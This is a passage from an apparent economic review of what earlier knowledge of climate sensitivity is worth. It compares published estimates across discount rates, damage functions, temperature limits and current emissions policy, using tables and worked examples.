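The factor β replaces a damage function. The modeller infers from the limit how much governments want to avoid 3°C of warming, instead of measuring the harm it would cause. This works only if the limit reflects what governments are willing to pay. If they adopted it with no intention of meeting it, both β and the estimated value of information would be too high.

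### A fifth of the cost of climate protection

Neubersch used twenty equally likely values of ECS and assumed that TCR rises with it, so learning one reveals the other. Learning both in 2015 instead of 2075 is worth 0.66% of world consumption every year, or about $347 billion a year at the 2012 level. The total cost of climate protection is 3.36% of consumption, counting both abatement and the priced risk of overshoot, so earlier learning would save about a fifth of it. Roughly two thirds of the gain comes from lower economic costs before 2050.

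The gain depends on which value of ECS the planner discovers. Learning that it is about 3.3°C to 3.8°C is worth nothing, because a path with a 66% chance of meeting the limit is already about right for those values. If ECS is lower, the planner saves on abatement, and if it is higher, the gain comes from reducing the overshoot.

The $347 billion is the yearly gain from learning sixty years sooner, not the value of learning one year sooner. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year and population stays constant, Neubersch's assumptions imply a discount rate of 5%, and the gains have a present value of about $11.6 trillion. Dividing this by sixty gives a rough average of $190 billion for each year of earlier knowledge, about three times the $60 billion implied by Hope's results. The first years are worth more than this average because half of the value disappears before 2030.

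A looser limit again makes learning the climate sensitivity much less valuable. When Neubersch tuned the penalty to a limit of about 3°C, learning it in 2015 instead of 2045 was worth 0.086% of consumption. Under the 2°C limit, learning it in 2015 instead of 2050 was worth 0.60%, seven times as much.

Neubersch converts the 0.086% into $19.4 billion and notes that Nordhaus and Popp's model gives a similar figure, $7.81 billion, for the same thirty years. But Neubersch applies the percentage to a single year of world output, while the gain recurs every year, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

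### One model with three objectives

Neubersch's estimate of the value of information stays nearly the same whether the penalty above 2°C follows a logarithm or the fourth power of temperature, because β takes a different value in each version and brings the planner back to the same limit. However, none of these versions penalizes temperatures below 2°C.

*Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered* (Khabbazan, 2022) applies a temperature limit in PRICE, the model behind Nordhaus and Popp's figure. The study updates PRICE to match the 2016 version of DICE and uses twenty values of ECS between 1.01°C and 7.15°C. The updated model cannot achieve a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, so the study uses a 50% chance, which is close to the strictest target the model can meet. Meeting that target requires a carbon price of more than $500 a tonne by 2020.

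Khabbazan ran the model with three objectives. The first is DICE's ordinary objective, which uses a damage function and no limit. The second is standard cost-risk analysis. The third is a revised form of cost-risk analysis in which the penalty begins at zero warming and β can change over time. Khabbazan let β change because the standard form keeps lowering temperatures after they peak, which costs more than meeting the limit requires.

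| Gain as a share of baseline welfare | Learning in 2020 instead of never | Learning in 2060 instead of never | Learning in 2020 instead of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage function | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Standard cost-risk analysis | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Revised cost-risk analysis | 0.07% | almost 0 | 0.07% |

(The study's summary gives the standard form a range of 1.6% to 1.2% for learning between 2020 and 2060. According to its detailed results, the value for 2060 is 0.4%, and 1.2% is the gain from learning in 2020 instead of 2060.)

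These percentages are shares of welfare, so we can't compare them with Neubersch's 0.66%, which is a share of consumption. Welfare in these models has no natural zero, so a percentage of it has no fixed dollar value. We can still compare results within the model, where learning 40 years earlier is worth about 50 times as much with standard cost-risk analysis as with the damage function.

Most of that difference probably arises because the standard form puts no penalty on warming below 2°C. A planner who learns that ECS is low can therefore let emissions rise until warming reaches 2°C. When the planner learns ECS in 2020, the chance of staying below 2°C falls from 50% to 26%, so much of the gain comes from emitting more.

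In the revised form, each extra tenth of a degree carries a penalty from the start, so learning that climate sensitivity is low gives little reason to cut emissions less. Learning that it is high also changes little, because emissions are already falling about as fast as the model allows. The carbon price hardly responds to learning before 2165. The same happened in the worked example when the best policy was to cut everything in both cases.

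Khabbazan changed the starting point of the penalty and the timing of β together, so the results do not separate their effects. The starting point probably matters more, because, without learning, the carbon prices in the two forms are nearly identical until 2165.

Khabbazan compares results under the damage function and a revised form of it. Learning ECS in 2020 is worth 0.10% of welfare with one and 0.07% with the other, and learning earlier is worth more with the revised form. These estimates don't support Khabbazan's conclusion that research into ECS could be worth funding under the damage function but has negligible benefits under the revised form.

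The large values from standard cost-risk analysis depend on treating 1.9°C of warming as no worse than 1.2°C. Governments apparently disagree, since they are aiming for 1.5°C. Any harm from warming below the temperature limit offsets part of what a planner saves by emitting more, so the standard analysis probably overstates the value of knowing equilibrium climate sensitivity.

### A tighter limit and slower learning

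Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, measured how much climate uncertainty affects policy, but did not put a dollar value on information. They joined DICE to a newer climate model and drew 600 equally likely versions of the Earth's response. They then compared a single plan for all 600 versions with a separate plan for each, made as if the planner knew that version was true.

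For a 50% chance of staying below 2°C, the single plan has a 2030 carbon price 8% above the median of the separate plans, and it reaches net-zero emissions three years earlier. For 1.5°C, the price is 64% higher and net zero comes 35 years earlier. The gap may be larger for 1.5°C partly because that limit is impossible to meet in some versions of the climate. Those versions have no separate plan, so they are left out of the median, but they still count in the single plan.

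Gasser and colleagues doubt that much of this gain will materialize. Learning would have to be very fast to affect the carbon price in 2030. Successfully limiting warming could also leave a signal in the temperature record that is too weak to estimate the key parameters from. Early knowledge of the climate would change policy most under the tightest limits, but ordinary observation may be slow to provide it in that case.

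### When the economy can't change quickly

Most of the models so far leave out adjustment costs, the extra expense of making the transition quickly, for example because skilled workers are scarce. Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2025), in *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate*, combined these costs with uncertainty about the climate. An earlier version, *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* (2024), represents this as uncertainty about the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it passes a temperature limit.

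Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte found that uncertainty makes policy more expensive, especially when there are adjustment costs, and shifts investment toward the early years. Investment changes most in sectors where cutting emissions is hardest, such as heavy industry and agriculture. All these effects grow the longer the uncertainty lasts. They arise because the distribution of possible carbon prices has a heavy tail, meaning there is a real chance of a very high price.

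A simple example shows why the length of the wait matters so much. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has a remaining budget of either 400 or 800 billion tonnes. If emissions decline steadily to zero, they must fall by 2 billion tonnes a year for 20 years under the smaller budget, or by 1 billion tonnes a year for 40 years under the larger. If each year's adjustment cost is the square of that year's cut in billions of tonnes, the total is 80 units for the smaller budget and 40 for the larger.

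A planner who doesn't know the budget, and must not exceed it, has to begin at the faster pace. If the planner learns after five years that the budget is 800, the pace can slow, and the total adjustment cost is 41.6 units, only 1.6 more than with knowledge from the start. If the planner learns this after fifteen years, emissions have already fallen to 10 billion tonnes and most of the cost has been incurred. The total is then about 61 units, or 21 more than with knowledge from the start, so tripling the wait makes the loss about 13 times as large.

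## How discounting and damages drive the figures

The estimates differ in almost everything that could affect the result. The table lists the main estimates, with the year of the dollars in brackets where it matters. The last column gives the value of learning one year sooner, which is the closest they have to a common measure.

| Estimate | What people learn | Compared with | Discount rate | Cost of warming | Result | Per year sooner |
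|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yohe | Whether ECS is ordinary or high | Learning 25 years later | 3% plus growth | 1.6% of output at 3°C | $0.7 billion (1990) | $28 million |
| Nordhaus and Popp | Every uncertain input, exactly | Learning a year later | Near market returns | One of the things learned | $1–2 billion | $1–2 billion |
| Hope | TCR, with the range halved | Never learning | About 1% plus growth | Gradual losses and a possible sudden loss of 15% | $10.3 trillion (2005) | $60 billion |
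| Harding and colleagues | ECS, exactly | Never learning | 3% | Quadratic, from DICE | $18 trillion | – |
| Cooke and colleagues, damages only | That warming is fast | A later signal from existing satellites | 3% | Quadratic, from DICE | $11.67 trillion (2008) | $250 billion |
| Cooke and colleagues, real option | That warming is fast | A later signal from existing satellites | 3% | The same, less abatement costs | $9.0 trillion (2008) | $450–600 billion |
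| Cooke and colleagues, clouds | That cloud feedback is strong | A later signal from existing satellites | 3% | The same, less abatement costs | $19.9 trillion (2008) | $574 billion |
| Neubersch | ECS and TCR, exactly | Learning 60 years later | About 5% | Penalty above 2°C | $11.6 trillion | $190 billion |
| Mori and Shiogama | ECS, exactly | Learning gradually | 0% | 2°C limit | $230 trillion (2005) | – |

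(A dash means that the published numbers don't give a yearly value. Harding and colleagues found that knowing ECS is worth less the later it comes, but they put a number on the drop only for solar geoengineering. Hope's yearly figure comes from the $0.6 trillion difference between learning by 2020 and learning by 2030.)

Even the figures in the last column aren't fully comparable. Nordhaus and Popp's is the value of resolving every uncertain input, while Hope's is the value of halving the uncertainty about one. The $250 billion is what a year's delay in launching CLARREO would cost, but the $450–600 billion is an average over the 15 to 20 years that CLARREO would save compared with the existing satellites. Cooke and colleagues also start from a world with no climate policy, which makes any signal look more valuable. Inflation matters much less, because US prices rose by only about half to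 two thirds between 1990 and 2008, while the figures differ several hundredfold.

Since the nine rows can't all be converted to one scale, we can only change one assumption at a time within a single model and see how much the estimate changes.

### A dollar of damage in 2100

In 2026, a dollar of damage in 2100 has a present value of about 16 cents at a discount rate of 2.5%, 11 cents at 3% and 3 cents at 5%. For damage in 2050, the values are 55, 49 and 31 cents. The choice of rate therefore matters most for damage far in the future, which is when most climate damage occurs. In the version of DICE that Cooke and colleagues used, with an ECS of 3°C and no climate policy, warming causes $2.3 trillion of damage in 2045 and $21.3 trillion in 2095.

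Cooke and colleagues ran their satellite calculation at all three rates, so their results show the effect of discounting alone. In the table, "extra" means the gain from acting on CLARREO's signal instead of the later signal from existing satellites.

| Trillions of 2008 dollars | 2.5% | 3% | 5% | Fall from 2.5% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All damage under business as usual | 345.4 | 209.1 | 43.0 | 8.0-fold |
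| Extra damage averted, DICE optimal path | 17.55 | 11.67 | 3.14 | 5.6-fold |
| Extra net benefit, DICE optimal path | 9.89 | 5.93 | 0.99 | 10-fold |
| Extra net benefit, 2.5°C path | 15.41 | 8.33 | 0.55 | 28-fold |
| Extra net benefit, Stern path | 14.71 | 6.54 | −1.21 | becomes a loss |
| Real option value | 16.70 | 9.00 | 1.07 | 15.6-fold |

On the DICE optimal path, a higher discount rate reduces the net benefit nearly twice as fast as it reduces the value of the averted damage, because the world pays for abatement early and avoids the damage late. Suppose a government can spend $100 billion now to avoid $600 billion of damage in fifty years. The avoided damage is worth $175 billion today at a discount rate of 2.5%, $137 billion at 3% and $52 billion at 5%. The cost is $100 billion at every rate, so the net gain falls from $75 billion to $37 billion and then becomes a loss of $48 billion.

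The variance formula from the worked example gives the same result more generally. In that formula, the value of perfect information is Var(D)/(4k), where D is the present value of the damage and k is the cost of removing all emissions. If a higher discount rate divides every D by x and k by y, it divides the value of information by x²/y. Damage comes later than abatement, so x is larger than y, and the value of information falls by a larger factor than the damage does. For example, if damages fell to a sixth and abatement costs to a half, the value of information would fall to an eighteenth.

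Some of the difference between 5.6 and 10 may instead arise because the averted damages come from the 2013 study, whose damage figures look doubtful, and the net benefits come from the 2016 study. But the four rows of 2016 results share a method, and they show the same pattern. The 2.5°C path requires more early spending than the DICE optimal path, and its net benefit falls 28-fold, compared with 10-fold for the optimal path.

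The real option value falls 15.6-fold because the best path changes with the discount rate. At 2.5%, the 2.5°C path has the largest extra net benefit of the three, and the option is worth only a little more than committing to that path in advance. At 5%, the DICE optimal path is the best, and the option is again worth only a little more than committing to it. A higher rate makes every path less attractive and leads the planner to choose a milder one, which offers less gain from an early start.

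### When earlier news loses money

At a 5% discount rate, switching to the Stern path in response to CLARREO's signal makes the world $1.56 trillion worse off than never switching. Switching in response to the later signal from existing satellites makes it $0.35 trillion worse off. CLARREO's value on this path is therefore minus $1.21 trillion.

The Stern path cuts emissions steeply from the start. At a 5% discount rate, those cuts cost more in present value than the damage they prevent, so switching to that path is a mistake. A better satellite only makes the switch happen sooner, which is worse because, as Cooke and colleagues write, "it is better to make a bad decision later rather than earlier".

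The value can be negative because the calculation assumes that the world must take the Stern path whenever the signal arrives. If people can choose among the paths, CLARREO is worth $1.07 trillion at the same discount rate.

The discount rate also determines how high ECS must be to justify drastic emissions cuts. At 2.5%, CLARREO's advantage is largest on the Stern path once ECS is above about 3.5°C. At 3%, ECS has to be above about 5°C, and at 5% the advantage on that path is mostly negative whatever the sensitivity. Two governments that agree about the climate could therefore disagree about whether an ECS of 4.5°C calls for drastic cuts if one uses a 2.5% rate and the other uses 3%.

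### The price of a year's delay moves less

The cost of waiting is much less sensitive to the discount rate than the total value. In the 2013 results, launching CLARREO in 2030 instead of 2020 has these effects:

| Discount rate | Value if launched in 2020 | Value if launched in 2030 | Share lost | Loss per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $17.55 trillion | $14.79 trillion | 16% | $276 billion |
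| 3% | $11.67 trillion | $9.16 trillion | 22% | $251 billion |
| 5% | $3.14 trillion | $1.88 trillion | 40% | $126 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2.5% to 5% cuts the total benefit 5.6-fold but the loss per year of delay only 2.2-fold. The loss falls less because a higher rate shrinks the total benefit but increases the share of it lost with each year of waiting. At 5%, postponing any sum by ten years reduces its present value by 39%, which accounts for nearly all of the 40% loss in the table.

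Discounting explains some of the gap between Nordhaus and Popp's estimate of $1–2 billion and Hope's $60 billion. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, Hope's assumptions imply a discount rate of about 3%, while economists in the 1990s typically used a rate nearer 5%. In the satellite results, moving from 5% to 3% doubles the yearly figure. Hope's estimate is 30 to 60 times larger, so unless his model responds very differently, discounting explains only a small part of the gap and damages have to explain much of the rest.

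### Which rate to use

Economists choose discount rates either by matching what investors actually earn or by deciding on ethical grounds how much weight future people should get. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) uses the first method. Its discount rate averages 4.25% a year up to 2100, which gives a social cost of carbon of $31 for a tonne emitted in 2015. With the low rate of the Stern Review, which uses the second method, the same model gives $197.

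Nordhaus points out that the gap between the discount rate and economic growth matters more than the rate itself. Damage in DICE is a share of output, so it grows as the economy does. If output grows by 2% a year, a loss of 1% of output also grows by 2% a year in dollars. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the present value of that loss falls by only about 0.5% with each later year. At 5%, it falls by about 3%, roughly six times as fast, although the discount rate has only doubled. In DICE, raising the rate from 2.5% to 5% cuts the social cost of carbon for 2015 by a factor of 6.5, from $128.50 to $19.70.

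Mori and Shiogama chose a discount rate of zero, which they call tentative. Their reason was that research pays off late, but this is a weak argument, since discounting is meant for comparing early costs with late benefits. A better argument for a low rate is that people born in 2080 matter as much as people alive now. Even someone who accepts that may want to discount, because the people of 2080 will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will help them less.

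A planner can also be unsure of the discount rate. If 2.5% and 5% are equally likely to be right, a dollar in 2100 is worth the average of 16.1 and 2.7 cents, or 9.4 cents. A constant rate of 3.25% gives the same value, and that is below the 3.75% midpoint of the two rates. For a dollar in 2200, the equivalent constant rate is 2.9%. It moves closer to the lower rate over time because the higher rate adds less and less to the average. Some economists therefore recommend a rate that declines over time. Cooke and colleagues were sympathetic to this idea but kept constant rates because there was no agreed path for the decline.

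The choice of discount rate can weaken even the satellite studies' most confident conclusion. According to slides from EIEE (2019), a new climate observing system would return $10 to $250 per dollar spent even if the economics were wrong by a factor of five. At a 5% discount rate, an extra $10 billion a year for 30 years has a present cost of $154 billion, and the real option value of $1.07 trillion is a return of about $7 per dollar. The system would still pay for itself, but its return would fall below the range on the slides.

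### Higher damages help, up to a point

Damages affect the value of information even more strongly than the discount rate does. In the worked example, damages (D) are $10 trillion if sensitivity is low and $50 trillion if it is high, and perfect information is worth $2.5 trillion. Raising both damage figures by half, to $15 trillion and $75 trillion, multiplies the value of information by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, to $5.625 trillion.

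Raising damages further eventually has the opposite effect, as the best policy approaches removing all emissions in both cases.

| Damages multiplied by | D if sensitivity is low | D if sensitivity is high | Best cut without knowing | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 38% | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 75 | 56% | 5.625 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 75% | 8.75 |
| 3 | 30 | 150 | 100% | 7.8 |
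| 4 | 40 | 200 | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | 300 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 80 | 400 | 100% | 0 |

(All amounts are in trillions of dollars.)

The value of learning the climate sensitivity peaks at about $9.4 trillion, when damages are 2.35 times their original level, and then declines. From a multiple of about 2.7 upward, a planner who doesn't know the sensitivity already removes all emissions, so learning it helps only if it turns out to be low enough to justify removing slightly less. At a multiple of 8, learning the sensitivity is worth nothing, because removing all emissions is justified even in the low-sensitivity case.

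A high estimate of climate damage makes research into climate sensitivity more valuable only as long as the amount we should cut emissions by still depends on that sensitivity.

As abatement gets cheaper, the value of information also rises and then falls. In the worked example, halving the cost of removing all emissions, from $40 trillion to $20 trillion, raises the value of perfect information from $2.5 trillion to about $4.4 trillion, because policy can respond more strongly to the news. Halving the cost again, to $10 trillion, lowers the value to $1.25 trillion, because nearly complete abatement is then worthwhile whatever the climate sensitivity. The slides from EIEE list a sudden fourfold fall in the cost of solar, wind and batteries among the things that would reduce the value of better observations. A fourfold fall in abatement cost also reduces the value in the worked example, but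 a twofold fall raises it.

### How far apart the models' damages are

The US government's working group on the social cost of carbon ran three models with the same emissions, economic growth, discount rates and distribution of ECS, which allows an unusually clean comparison of damages. Nordhaus reports the results for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2010 dollars. None of the estimates in the table above uses the third model, FUND.

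| Model | 2.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE | $105 | $74 | $23 |
| DICE | $59 | $40 | $12 |
| FUND | $37 | $22 | $3 |

The social cost of carbon corresponds to D in the worked example, because both measure what the world saves by emitting a little less. At a 3% discount rate, PAGE's social cost of carbon is 1.85 times that of DICE. If the spread between low and high sensitivity is wider in the same proportion, information should be worth about 3.4 times as much in PAGE as in DICE (1.85 squared). On the same assumption, it should be worth about 11 times as much in PAGE as in FUND.

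The published estimates don't fit this pattern neatly, since Hope's results from PAGE and those of Harding and colleagues from a version of DICE imply similar values for perfect information. ECS is more uncertain than TCR, and that extra uncertainty could easily offset the difference in damages.

### Would it be better to study the damage?

Damages are also uncertain, though the analysis so far has treated them as known, and research could reduce that uncertainty. Newbold and Marten (2014), in *The value of information for integrated assessment models of climate change*, compared the value of research on damages with that of research on climate sensitivity. Their model has three unknowns: ECS, the damage from an extra degree at low temperatures, and the damage from an extra degree at high temperatures. They imagined a new study of each, with varying precision, and calculated the largest fixed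 share of consumption a planner would give up to see its results before setting a carbon tax.

In the central results, the most valuable study is the one about damage at high temperatures. Most of the underlying empirical work covers warming up to 3°C, so a planner has little evidence about damage beyond that. A planner who knew ECS exactly might know that the world is heading for 4.5°C, say, but not whether that means losing 5% of output or 25%.

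Extending the variance formula shows what determines the ranking. If the eventual damage is m × S², where S is ECS and m is the loss per squared degree, and m and S are independent, then the value of learning either one is proportional to the square of its relative spread. Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the average, calculated for S² in the case of sensitivity. The quantity with the larger relative spread is therefore worth more to know.

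*Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (Bjordal, Storelvmo and Smith, 2021) applies two damage functions to the results of two climate models, one with an ECS of 2.5°C and the other 5.3°C. The milder function is an older one of Nordhaus's, with m = 0.0028. The steeper one, with m = 0.0100, comes from Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner's 2017 review of damage estimates. At 6°C of warming, the world loses 9.3% of its economic output under the first function and 26.5% under the second.

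If each pair of values is equally likely, the relative spread is 56% for m and 64% for S². Knowing ECS is then worth about 1.3 times as much as knowing the damage function. But the higher ECS value, 5.3°C, is above the IPCC's very likely range. Replacing it with 4°C, the top of the likely range, lowers the spread for S² to 44%, and knowing the damage function becomes worth 1.6 times as much as knowing ECS. Progress in climate science has therefore made studying damages relatively more valuable.

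Bjordal and colleagues found that uncertainty about the damage function mattered only slightly more than uncertainty about ECS for losses up to 2100. That fits the calculation reasonably well, since much of the extra warming from a high ECS comes after 2100.

Learning ECS is worth about 12 times as much if the steep damage function is right as if the mild one is. With the IPCC's likely range, learning both ECS and the damage function is worth about 12% more than the sum of learning each alone. One argument for studying damages first is that the answer would show how much to spend on studying ECS.

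A world total also hides large differences between countries. In Bjordal and colleagues' projections, India loses and Russia gains under every combination of climate model and damage function. Germany, which is slightly cooler than the temperature at which productivity peaks, could gain or lose. A global planner adds these gains and losses together, but a government deciding what research to fund may care mostly about the effect on its own country.

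### Why a temperature limit changes the ranking

*Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs* (Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025) examines which inputs most change the emissions path recommended by the RICE50+ model. Climate sensitivity is the most important input when the model has to keep warming below 2°C. When the model instead balances damages against abatement costs, the most important inputs are emissions per dollar of economic output and the cost of cutting those emissions.

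Even if an input changes the path a lot, knowing it may not be worth much, because several paths may be about equally good. Still, the result helps explain why the studies that impose a limit tend to find large values for knowing ECS.

A temperature limit also has an effect similar to a much steeper damage function. Using the DICE model, Nordhaus calculated that keeping warming below 2.5°C at all times required a carbon price of $184 a tonne in 2015, six times the price that balances damages against costs. A planner who accepts this limit therefore acts as if each tonne did six times as much harm as DICE's damage function implies. If the limit applies only to the average over a hundred years, the price is $107.

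### Newer estimates of damage

Most estimates in the table use damage functions from 2015 or earlier. Newer work generally points to higher damages, but some of its most striking results have been called into question.

Nordhaus's revisions show that a higher social cost of carbon need not mean more damage per degree. Between the 2013 and 2016 versions of DICE, the social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 rose from $50 to $87 at a 3% discount rate. Much of the increase came from modelling more accurately how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Nordhaus also rebuilt the damage function, because the published survey behind the 2013 version contained several numerical errors. In the new function, the loss is 8.5% of income for 6°C of warming and 2.1% for 3°C, not far from the 1.6% that Yohe used for 3°C twenty years earlier.

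The Howard and Sterner function gives a loss of about 8.3% at 3°C. By the square rule, using that loss in Yohe's calculation would multiply the value of learning ECS early by about 27, from $0.7 billion to about $19 billion, or $750 million for each year sooner. The satellite studies' estimates would be less sensitive to higher damages, because the studies fix the emissions paths in advance and don't let policy become stricter as damages rise. If damages were 3.5 times as high, the averted damages would also be about 3.5 times as high, which would raise the 2013 value from $11.67 trillion to about $41 trillion.

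In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency published new values for the social cost of carbon, based on newer damage studies and a newer climate model. For a tonne emitted in 2020, they are $120 at a near-term discount rate of 2.5% and $190 at 2%. The working group's average for the three older models was $67 at 2.5%, or about $80 after adjusting for inflation. The new figure at that rate is about 50% higher. By the square rule, this makes information worth roughly 2.25 times as much. Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 2% raises the social cost by more than the newer science did.

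Statistical studies of how whole economies respond to temperature have produced much larger damage estimates. Maximilian Kotz and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2024 that past emissions had already committed the world to losing 19% of its income by the middle of the century. Other researchers then showed that the result depended heavily on faulty economic data for Uzbekistan and that the study had understated its uncertainty. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. Kotz and colleagues' corrected estimate for mid-century is 17%, with a wider range around it. Any value-of-information estimate based on the original paper needs recalculating.

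In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig compared the world's output with global temperature instead of each country's own. They estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by 12%, and that a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than $1,000 of damage. Such estimates are hard to check because the world has only one temperature record and many other things have affected its output.

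*Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations*, a working paper from the Environmental Protection Agency's economics centre, tries to make several of these statistical studies comparable for the United States. It also compares them with studies that add up damages one kind at a time, such as deaths from heat or flooded property. This comparison is needed because adding up damages misses any that nobody has studied, while a statistical link between temperature and output misses harm that doesn't show up in output.

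In the estimates from the 1990s, with damages of one or two percent of output and modest emissions cuts, these factors all raise the value of knowing climate sensitivity. With damages of $1,000 a tonne, the effect could reverse. If eliminating even the last tonne of emissions costs less than that, a planner should eliminate all emissions as fast as possible whether ECS is 2°C or 5°C.

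## Starting policy, remaining uncertainty and whether anyone acts on the news

The value of information also depends on the people who receive it. Every estimate assumes a policy they would follow without it, a range of climate sensitivities they still think possible, and a response to what they learn.

### Paying for the policy as well as the news

In the worked example, perfect information is worth $2.5 trillion to a world that already makes the best single cut, 37.5% of emissions. If the world would otherwise make some other cut, a₀, learning the sensitivity appears to be worth more:

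apparent value = Var(D)/(4k) + k(a₀ − a*)²

Here a* is the best single cut and k is the $40 trillion cost of removing all emissions. The first term is the value of the information. The second is the cost of starting with the wrong policy, which governments could avoid without any news.

| Cut before the news | Value of information | Gain from fixing the starting policy | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
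| 0% | 2.5 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 37.5% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

(Amounts are in trillions of dollars.)

Because the second term is a square, the first steps of climate policy remove most of it. Going a third of the way to the best cut removes more than half of the term.

The satellite studies start from business as usual, as in the top row. Cooke and colleagues defend this by arguing that uncertainty about the climate is one of the most important reasons politicians delay a comprehensive policy. If so, the news would cause the policy, and both terms would count toward the value of the research. But governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the IPCC's likely range for ECS was still 1.5°C to 4.5°C, so they adopted at least some policy without the news.

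### How far emissions have already moved

In Cooke and colleagues' business-as-usual scenario, the world emits 12.4 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025 and 14.6 billion in 2035, which implies about 12.6 billion in 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2026, or 11.8 billion tonnes of carbon. The DICE optimal path would allow about 10.1 billion. The projected total is therefore about a third of the way from business as usual to the optimal path.

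Projected warming suggests more progress. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest emissions report, reposted by the climate blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In the satellite studies, with an ECS of 3°C, the world warms by about 3.6°C by 2100 under business as usual and 2.6°C on the optimal path. Existing policy therefore achieves about four fifths of the reduction in warming that the optimal path would bring. This fraction is rough because the two sets of temperatures come from different climate models.

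This is less impressive given that emissions are running above all the main baseline scenarios in the newest set for climate models, including the one called "High" (Katz-Rosene 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*). Fossil emissions did fall by 0.4% this year, but the Global Carbon Project attributes part of the fall to the conflict in Iran. The satellite studies' business-as-usual scenario has still higher emissions, so it looks too pessimistic even compared with a disappointing year.

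We can use the satellite results to estimate what CLARREO would be worth if the world were already on the DICE optimal path. The published real option value includes the gain from moving to that path sooner, which a world already on it would not get from the satellite. Subtracting that gain leaves the value of moving to a stricter path when the signal justifies one.

| Discount rate | Real option value from business as usual | Already on the DICE optimal path |
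|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $16.7 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| 3% | $9.0 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 5% | $1.07 trillion | $0.08 trillion |

Even the values in the last column are probably too high, because they use the signal dates from the business-as-usual path. Lower emissions slow the warming and delay the signal. On the optimal path with an ECS of 3°C, the planet never warms by more than about 0.24°C per decade, and the rate drops below the 0.2°C trigger around 2070. Such a small excess would be hard to confirm by satellite before it disappeared.

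Estimates that impose a temperature limit have the opposite problem. They assume planners already obey the limit, and much of the value comes from relaxing expensive cuts if sensitivity proves to be low, but governments can't save money on cuts they aren't making. According to the UN report, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 for a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C. Full implementation of the new national pledges would reduce them by 11% to 15%.

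### What the 2021 assessment leaves to learn

The 2021 range of 2°C to 5°C is much narrower than the ranges behind some of the dollar figures. *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2025) fits a lognormal curve, which has a long tail toward high values, to each of the last two IPCC assessments. The mean rises slightly, from 3.2°C in 2013 to 3.3°C in 2021, while the standard deviation falls from 2.0°C to 0.8°C.

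If damage were proportional to ECS, the narrowing would have removed 84% of the variance and therefore the same share of the value of perfect information. If damage grows with the square of ECS, it removed about 94%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because much of the lost variance was in the far tail, where the best policy would have been to cut all emissions anyway. Even so, most of the value that perfect information had in 2013 may be gone.

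Sherwood and Forest (2024) reviewed the work since then and judged the recent distributions still approximately valid.

How much this matters depends on the prior behind each estimate. The satellite studies used a prior with a 10% chance of an ECS above 6°C, while the curve for the 2021 assessment puts that chance below half a percent. An early signal is worth more when sensitivity is higher, so the satellite studies' values would fall if they used the 2021 curve. Hope's TCR range and Mori and Shiogama's eight ECS values already fit the 2021 assessment, so their estimates don't need this correction.

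The remaining uncertainty still matters. ECS values of 2.5°C and 4°C are both within the likely range, and if damages are quadratic in warming, the higher value eventually leads to 2.6 times as much damage.

### A fivefold spread in the social cost of carbon

*Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this remaining uncertainty matters for climate policy. It replaced the climate equations in DICE with FaIR, a better simple climate model, and ran the combined model with 1,001 sets of climate parameters that together match observed warming and the IPCC's 2021 ranges. For each set, it found the best emissions path under three discounting assumptions, two of them chosen so that warming would end up near the Paris targets.

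| Scenario | Discount rate | Social cost of carbon in 2023 (5–95% range) | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, billion tonnes (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Optimal" | 3.1% | $26 ($15–44) | 45 (39 to 49) |
| Well below 2°C | 1.4% | $439 ($237–934) | 15 (2 to 24) |
| 1.5°C with overshoot | 0.6% | $1,759 ($821–4,434) | 2 (−14 to 12) |

In the 1.5°C scenario, climate uncertainty alone makes the social cost of carbon vary by a factor of five. (The abstract gives the range of 2050 emissions as −12 to +14, but the results give −14 to +12.) ECS causes only part of this variation. Its correlation with the social cost is 0.74 in the two stricter scenarios and 0.51 in the "optimal" one. If these relationships were linear, ECS would account for a little over half of the variance in the stricter scenarios and about a quarter in the other. Present-day aerosol cooling has a correlation with the social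 cost of about 0.6 in magnitude in all three scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest it may be easier to pin down than ECS.

Each of the 1,001 planners already knows the climate, so the gap between $821 and $4,434 is not the cost of not knowing it. The value of information is the loss from deciding without it minus the loss from deciding with it. The study does not provide the first loss, because it has no run in which a planner chooses one path for all 1,001 climates.

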